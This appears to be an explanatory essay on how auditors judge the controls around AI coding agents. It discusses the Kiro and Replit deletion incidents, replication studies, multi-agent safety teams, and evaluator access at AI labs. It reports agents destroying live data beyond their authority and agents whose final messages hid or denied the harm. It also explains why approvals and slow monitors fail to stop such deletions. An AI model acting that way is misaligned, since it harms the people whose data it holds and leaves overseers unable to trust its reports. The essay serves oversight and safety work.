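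Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. It did not confirm or deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment.

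According to Amazon, a control existed but someone had set it up wrongly. The Stack quotes the company as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. If Amazon's rules called for a narrower role, a financial auditor would call this a deficiency in operation, and the immediate repair would be to narrow the role. If the rules allowed the broad role, the design was deficient, and correcting one engineer's settings would leave others with the same access.

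The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that peer review became mandatory only after the incidents. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". This account suggests that narrowing one role would not be enough, because nobody had to check a destructive change before the agent made it.

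Both accounts could be true. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access after the event, which would make little sense if one role's broad permissions had been the only weakness. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. If a colleague only approves the engineer's access at the start of the day, the review won't catch a bad decision the agent makes that afternoon.

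Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual change. That is right about the permissions, which determined what anyone using the role could do. But the agent may still have mattered, because an engineer with the same role might have chosen a less drastic repair. The public accounts don't settle how much the agent contributed. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what Kiro was asked to do, what it could see and how often engineers in that position delete an environment. Ng and colleagues mark the case as disputed in their survey, which seems right.

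### Rebuilding the incidents

An experiment can test whether the cause given in a report could have produced the harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

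Excluding unsuitable cases left 72 incidents that had caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was usually doing its task and missed an ordinary danger, such as a test database that was also the live one.

The incident labels only partly show whether controls were missing. In 21 of the 72 incidents, the agent took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required. In seven, the agent broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, so a written instruction existed but failed. The largest group, with 23 incidents, involved the wrong database, file, recipient or amount. That label describes the agent's mistake but not whether anyone had tried to guard against it. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since another model relabeled all 72 incidents and agreed on the cause in 55.

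Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline simulations with invented data. For the Replit deletion, they created a project under a code freeze in which running the software's tests wiped the live database. A comparison version had the same freeze and task but used a temporary database for the tests. Across five current models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 comparison sessions.

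The freeze was in force in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The separate database protected the records even when the agent ran the tests, whereas the freeze worked only if the agent recognized that running a test would break it and obeyed. The results also varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions, so a company that had tested only that model might have thought the shared database was safe.

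Across all simulations, the five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard blamed for it and in at most 1% of sessions without that hazard. Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications. The five current models reproduced 57 of the 108, and older or weaker models reproduced another 23. Another 16 worked only after the researchers revised them, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The 89% is a good measure of how many reports describe a mistake that some model can make, but it would overstate how many describe one that current models still make.

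The Kiro report is among those the researchers had trouble reproducing. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the environment in any of 30 sessions. This doesn't show that the report is false, because press accounts describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. Thirty sessions without harm are also compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 11% for that model in that simulation.

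Wang and colleagues also tested safeguards taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. Added together across the five models, the results were:

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Checks on its tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 |

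The safeguards were not all tested on the same tasks, so the table gives only a rough ranking. That ranking still fits the Replit result, in that the weakest group of safeguards depends most on the model's own behavior.

Confirmation got its perfect score with a simulated user, a program that approved only what the task had asked for, so the result shows what an approval step can do with an ideal reviewer, not with a tired employee. The 135 sessions also came from a much smaller number of tasks, so they aren't 135 independent tests. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task less often with confirmation (7 of 27 sessions) than without any safeguard (94 of 234). The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation, although the tasks differed here too.

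The researchers took the replications in which each model had usually caused harm and changed one thing at a time. Restating the rule in the user's message did little, and harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. A warning after each tool output worked better if it named both the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the live database. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, but other models did so in up to 62%. The company could improve its written instruction by adding such warnings, but it would still need the permissions.

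An agent's own account of an incident can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The PocketOS agent's much-quoted confession is therefore weak evidence of which control failed, and the access token and the cloud provider's records are much better evidence.

### Reviewers and a safety lead

A company might add more agents and have them check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In one task, a single agent or a team of agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

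The researchers set two goals that no program could meet together. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

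Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. But greater capability didn't always mean a larger gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

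Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of organizing reviews: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. They also tested each version with reviewers explicitly told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. The function auditor could list all of these reviews as controls because each has a clear safety function, but the evidence auditor would have good reason to reject them for this task.

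Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, although results varied across models. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, including other programmers' work. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but on the news task it closed only part of the gap for one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

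The likely explanation is that agents in a team left safety to someone else. They were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing sick patients, and fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis runs, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The written specification hardly changed how often the programmers tested the whole program, so it apparently worked by making them more cautious in their own parts.

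The 84% figure deserves some caution because the language model that identified the behaviors from transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. This could have influenced what it identified, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The explanation also fits the news task less well. All five models were from Anthropic, and the benchmark was a single agent's behavior, which isn't necessarily safe enough for a hospital.

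Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them. The lead, by contrast, had both the responsibility and the power to make changes. These were teams of AI agents, so the result doesn't transfer directly to people, but it suggests that a laboratory would gain little from publishing the name of a policy owner who can't change the policy.

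## How would an auditor judge the controls in one agent deployment?

The invented company has one agent and seven measures, each with an owner who has the power to change it. Suppose the company hires a third auditor to assess how well the measures protect its customers' records. For each measure, whether or not the company calls it a control, she will report what it is for, whether it works, what evidence she has and how much credit it deserves.

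The auditor works in a fixed order: she names the hazard, states each measure's function, checks the design, checks that the measure is operating, tests its effect, looks for causes that could defeat several measures together, assigns credit and writes the finding. This order helps her avoid some mistakes, such as giving the stop switch credit for passing every drill before she has measured how long a deletion takes.

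### Claims that evidence can settle

The hazard is that live customer records can be deleted without authorization, and the auditor counts a record lost in a wrong merge as deleted. The company recently revoked the agent's permission to delete customer records by any command, but the agent can still merge accounts because that is part of its job. Its log shows that last year it issued 50 commands that it no longer has permission to run. The company accepts one destructive incident in ten years, or 0.1 a year.

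The company also tells customers that a person approves every command that would destroy their data. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor therefore rewrites the claim to say that, under version 4 of the approval policy, an employee approved every command that removed customer records from the live database in October, before the command ran. The three relevant records are one written by the agent's software, one written by the approval software, and the database's own record of every change. A separate team runs the database.

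The rewritten claim exposes a problem before the auditor has tested anything. The database's log shows merges that removed customer records in October, and none has an approval. If the policy covers merges, any one of them contradicts the claim. If it doesn't, the claim may be true, but customers probably read it as covering more than it does.

Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Suppose a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. One email went out after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for it, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Permission may have existed, so the auditor should report the verdict as undecidable, not as a violation, and list the lost log as a separate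 finding.

Zhao proves in a simple model that supporting a claim takes more evidence than contradicting it. In October, the agent could have issued two commands, both with approval. Or it could have issued those two plus a third without approval, and left the third out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which one happened, and a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable". A digital signature on the log doesn't help, because it covers only the entries that are there. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would show every deletion and that the agent's own team can't change. The database's record may be good enough.

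Zhao hasn't tested the method on real audits, but it closely follows what financial auditors already do.

### Checking the design

The permissions are the easiest measure to judge. The auditor reads the list of rights and confirms that the agent's account can't delete a customer record. She also looks for other credentials the agent could reach, because PocketOS's agent used a token it found on the user's machine.

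The approval software holds deletions, including those inside scripts, but it lets merges through. Even careful tests of the reviewers won't reveal this, because the reviewers never see the merges. The auditor also checks what an approval covers. In Zhao's email example, the policy requires each permission to name the recipient and include a digital fingerprint of the attachment, so nobody can swap the file afterward. The company's approvals should likewise each apply to one exact command. If a reviewer approves "remove duplicates" and the agent then chooses which accounts are duplicates, the approval restricts very little.

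For the monitor, timing matters most. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for deciding whether to enforce a rule while an agent is running:

- Can the system observe the event before it happens or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough to automate?
- Can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
- If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct what happened?

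The monitor has access to the commands, and "no deletions" is a clear rule. But its alerts take 12 minutes to reach staff, and a deletion takes 9 seconds, so the agent could complete 80 deletions before anyone knew about the first. The monitor can help with reconstruction and recovery but not with prevention. Koch and Wellbrock would say the rule is in the wrong place, not that it failed. Their framework is based on a review of 24 sources, not an experiment, but the finding that the monitor can't prevent deletions depends only on the alert and deletion times.

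The obvious fix is to check each command before it runs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which suggests that the delay would be negligible in a nine-second operation. But an automatic check might not recognize a bad merge. Two records for J. Smith at one address may belong to one customer or to a father and son, so "no wrong merges" isn't a clear enough rule to automate fully, and a person may have to decide.

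The stop switch and the monitor form a single barrier against a deletion in progress, so the 12-minute delay applies to both.

### Checking that the measures are operating

A well-designed control may be switched off in practice, so the auditor turns to the records. Nian and colleagues say she must be able to learn from them what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the record.

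A log can easily omit important context. For example, it may show that an employee approved a deletion but not that the approval step had already refused a similar request, which the agent then reworded and resubmitted. An auditor who saw only the final approval would think everything had gone smoothly.

A single missing field can also make an otherwise excellent log useless for checking a claim. If the approval record doesn't identify the command each approval was for, the auditor can't match approvals to deletions. The company's claim about approvals is then undecidable for every command, even if the log holds millions of entries. Nian and colleagues prove this as a general result and acknowledge that it isn't deep, but it is useful to know before choosing logging software.

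The company's log has all the fields. The auditor compares it with the database's record in both directions and finds every October change in both, so the log is complete for that month. But nobody at the company reads it, and it hasn't protected any records. The auditor got her figure of 50 forbidden commands a year from the log, and the company could have done the same at any time.

Her comparison is stronger evidence than a signature would have been. Zhao cites an experiment on a log that an agent's software kept about itself, with each entry carrying a fingerprint of the one before. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the fingerprints revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28.

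### Testing the effect

The auditor tries 299 different forbidden writes on a copy of the database with the same permissions, and none succeeds. She can be 95% confident, by the formula for tests with no failures, that the permissions fail on at most 1% of such writes.

She then plants 400 harmful requests among the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers stop 372 and approve 28, so her best estimate of their miss rate is 7%, with an upper bound of about 9.5% at 95% confidence. She also checks who approved each of the 28, because the average wouldn't show whether most of them came from one reviewer. If they did, the company could fix the problem by training or reassigning that reviewer.

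The monitor flags 270 of 300 planted commands. The stop switch passes 20 of 20 drills, which supports a failure rate of at most about 14%. In each drill, someone told the employee to press the switch, so the drills didn't test whether an employee would notice an alert and decide to act. If staff responded to every alert, the monitor and switch together might stop an hours-long harmful script about three-quarters of the time, but they would not stop a nine-second deletion.

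One of the four backup restorations fails. Four trials are too few to estimate the failure rate, which could be as high as about 75%. The reason for the failure would be more informative. If somebody typed the wrong password, the other backups are probably fine, but if the software can't read backups made before last year's upgrade, all of those are useless.

She leaves the written instruction untested, since she wouldn't rely on it to keep the company within its limit anyway.

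### One mistake, two failures

Of 50 forbidden attempts a year, the permissions let through at most 0.5. If the reviewers at the approval step miss 7% of those, there will be at most 0.035 incidents a year, or about one in 29 years. The auditor can rely on this estimate only if the 7% miss rate holds for the attempts that get past the permissions.

But the auditor wrote an accurate description for each of the 400 planted requests, whereas real requests come with the agent's own explanation. Suppose the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and asks to delete 4,000 customer records, with the note "clearing test data". The mistake that led to the request also led to the note, which misleads the reviewer. Reviewers may miss close to 100% of requests like this, however well they did in her test.

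She therefore watches them work. The approval screen displays the agent's explanation in large type and hides the command behind a link, and most reviewers tell her that they seldom open it. As in layer of protection analysis, she gives no credit to a safeguard that the initiating mistake can disable. The result depends heavily on this decision:

| Assumption | Calculation | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
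| Permissions alone | 50 × 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Reviewers judge the command independently | 50 × 0.01 × 0.07 | 0.035 |
| The same, with the upper bound for reviewers | 50 × 0.01 × 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation | 50 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Permissions alone, after 2,995 clean tests | 50 × 0.001 | 0.05 |

The company's limit is 0.1 a year. It meets that limit if its reviewers read the commands, but it can't show that it does if they read only the explanations. The company could redesign the screen to show each command's effect as calculated by the database itself, such as "deletes 4,112 customers". The auditor would then repeat her test with misleading explanations.

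The last row shows an easier way to meet the limit, because a program can automatically try many forbidden commands, though the extra commands would have to differ in substance from the first 299. The company should probably do both, since the approval step would be the only prevention left if someone widened the agent's rights.

These figures exclude wrong merges, which neither measure stops. The auditor has no estimate of how often wrong merges happen and gives no measure credit for preventing them.

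### Who audits the auditor?

The log has far more entries than one person can read, so the auditor may want an AI agent to help. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of these: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

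The auditor's firm is separate from the company but is paid by it, so it scores 2 for control. If her AI assistant has the same model, tools and setup as the company's agent, the score for shared components is 0. A simple script that compares the two logs could score 3 if it reads them through its own connection. The evidence scores only 1 because the company's administrators could rewrite the logs. The company could raise this to 2 by signing its records and regularly depositing their fingerprints with an outside party.

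Ghanem and Al-Bander take their argument about shared components from reliability engineering. Suppose an agent and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses come from something they share, such as a blind spot in the same model. Both then miss just over 9% of faults, almost always because of the shared cause. The reviewer therefore catches only about a tenth of the faults the agent missed. If an internal audit team reports 60% of what the reviewer catches, it reports 5.9% of the faults the agent missed. Adding more reviewers that use the same model hardly helps, because they have the same blind spot.

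Ghanem and Al-Bander make clear that the 90% and the 60% are assumptions, so the 5.9% isn't a measurement of any real audit. They do cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Those judges scored text, and auditing may be different. The rule about the lowest grade is also debatable, because a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence measure different things. The auditor would do better to publish all three grades, so that the company can see what to improve.

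Assessors already depend on AI agents. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these AI agents was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

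### What access changes

The auditor can open any file at the company but none at the firm that makes the agent's model. If that firm claims to have trained the model to avoid destructive commands, she cannot check this.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, built a prototype AI auditor with a verdict for this situation, "not externally verifiable", which is distinct from "unknown". When the prototype couldn't establish whether an agent's sources were up to date, it returned "unknown" and recommended a test that the agent's owner could run. When it couldn't inspect an agent's private configuration, it did not claim to have verified anything and listed the evidence it would need. By this distinction, the company's written instruction is "unknown" because the company could test it, while the model maker's training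 is "not externally verifiable", at least for this auditor.

The prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios tested, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the result is weak evidence of how often the prototype would miss a real problem. The verdict is still worth adopting, because it stops an auditor from treating a supplier's promise as evidence and from reporting that the supplier has done something wrong.

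An evaluator working inside the model maker may be able to judge controls that would otherwise be marked "not externally verifiable". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

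OpenAI took a different approach in November 2026, agreeing to different terms with each of four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

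thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo will assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. By Zhao's reasoning, one confirmed attempt would contradict this claim, but to support it Apollo would need records that cover all internal use and that the models couldn't have avoided. Apollo has agreed to report the questions it couldn't assess, and if those records have gaps, this claim should be among them.

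Access to people may matter as much as access to files. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Von Arx's objection is a good one because formal records can leave out problems that staff know about. At Buncefield, supervisors knew that the fuel gauge kept sticking but didn't always log it, so an auditor who read only the logs would have underestimated the problem.

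#### Limits on publication

Giving evaluators deep access helps outsiders only if the evaluators can report what they found. According to CNA, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

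According to Apollo's explanation of its terms at OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

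In an earlier review, conducted in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Readers can conclude that the monitor had serious gaps, but they have no independent evidence that OpenAI fixed them.

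Some secrecy is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The database company would want the same if its auditor found a way around the permissions. Evaluators can also tell readers how much a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

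Even the best of these arrangements wouldn't get a high grade from Ghanem and Al-Bander. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so it is more independent than the database company's auditor. But Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it, whereas a 3 for control requires that a third party appoint the auditor and that the auditor have an enforceable right of access. The evidence would also be grade 1, even if six people had full access to the logs, because Anthropic could have altered them. Readers have to trust that it hasn't, though the grade is no reason to suspect it.

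Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that giving auditors technical information improves an audit but increases the risk of leaks. Using in-house auditors reduces this risk, they write, but raises more doubts about independence. They also expect audits of a model's behavior to go out of date quickly, and audits of access controls and logging to stay current longer.

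A favorable report about the model wouldn't change how much credit the auditor gives the permissions, but it might change her estimate of how often they are needed. If an embedded evaluator found that a new version issues destructive commands half as often in comparable work, she might reduce her figure of 50 attempts a year to 25. If the new version instead issued 500 destructive commands a year, the permissions would let through up to 5 of them, even though they were as effective as before.

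### The finding

The auditor reports that forbidden commands could destroy live records up to 0.5 times a year, with 95% confidence in the failure rate behind that figure. This is five times the company's limit. She adds that wrong merges are a separate danger with no effective control, and that the company needs to state whether its public claim about human approval covers merges.

A financial auditor would call the merge gap, the slow alerts and the approval screen deficiencies in design. The failed restoration looks like a deficiency in operation, though that could change when the company finds the cause. The most urgent repair is to require approval before merging accounts with different addresses, because it deals with a danger that nothing else on the list prevents.

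The auditor also needs to specify when her tests should be repeated. Levy and Berger describe an agent that handled sensitive work in an aerospace company's legal department. When asked, nobody could say how they would find out if the agent stopped working properly, or who would be alerted. Levy and Berger recommend writing down the conditions an agent must meet and checking them on a schedule and after relevant changes. At the company she is auditing, a change to the agent's rights should trigger a new permissions test, a change to the approval screen should trigger new planted requests, and a new model should trigger a new count of forbidden attempts.

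| Measure | Function | Status | Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Tell the agent not to delete records | In place, effect unknown | None | None |
| Permissions | Block forbidden writes | Capable and operating, but merges are allowed | 0 of 299 forbidden writes succeeded | Cuts 50 attempts a year to at most 0.5; none against merges |
| Human approval | Let a person refuse a destructive command | Operating, but merges bypass it and reviewers rely on the agent's explanation | Reviewers stopped 372 of 400 planted requests that had accurate descriptions | None now; would cut 0.5 to 0.035 if reviewers judged the commands independently |
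| Monitor | Detect harmful commands and alert staff | Operating, but too slow to prevent a deletion | 270 of 300 flagged; alerts take 12 minutes and a deletion 9 seconds | None for prevention |
| Activity log | Give staff a record to review | Complete but unread | Matched the database's own record for October | None |
| Stop switch | Disconnect the agent | Works when someone presses it, but depends on the monitor's alert | 20 of 20 drills passed; failure rate at most about 14% | None against a nine-second deletion |
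| Backups | Restore lost records | Unreliable, cause unknown | 1 of 4 restorations failed | None until the company explains and fixes the failure |
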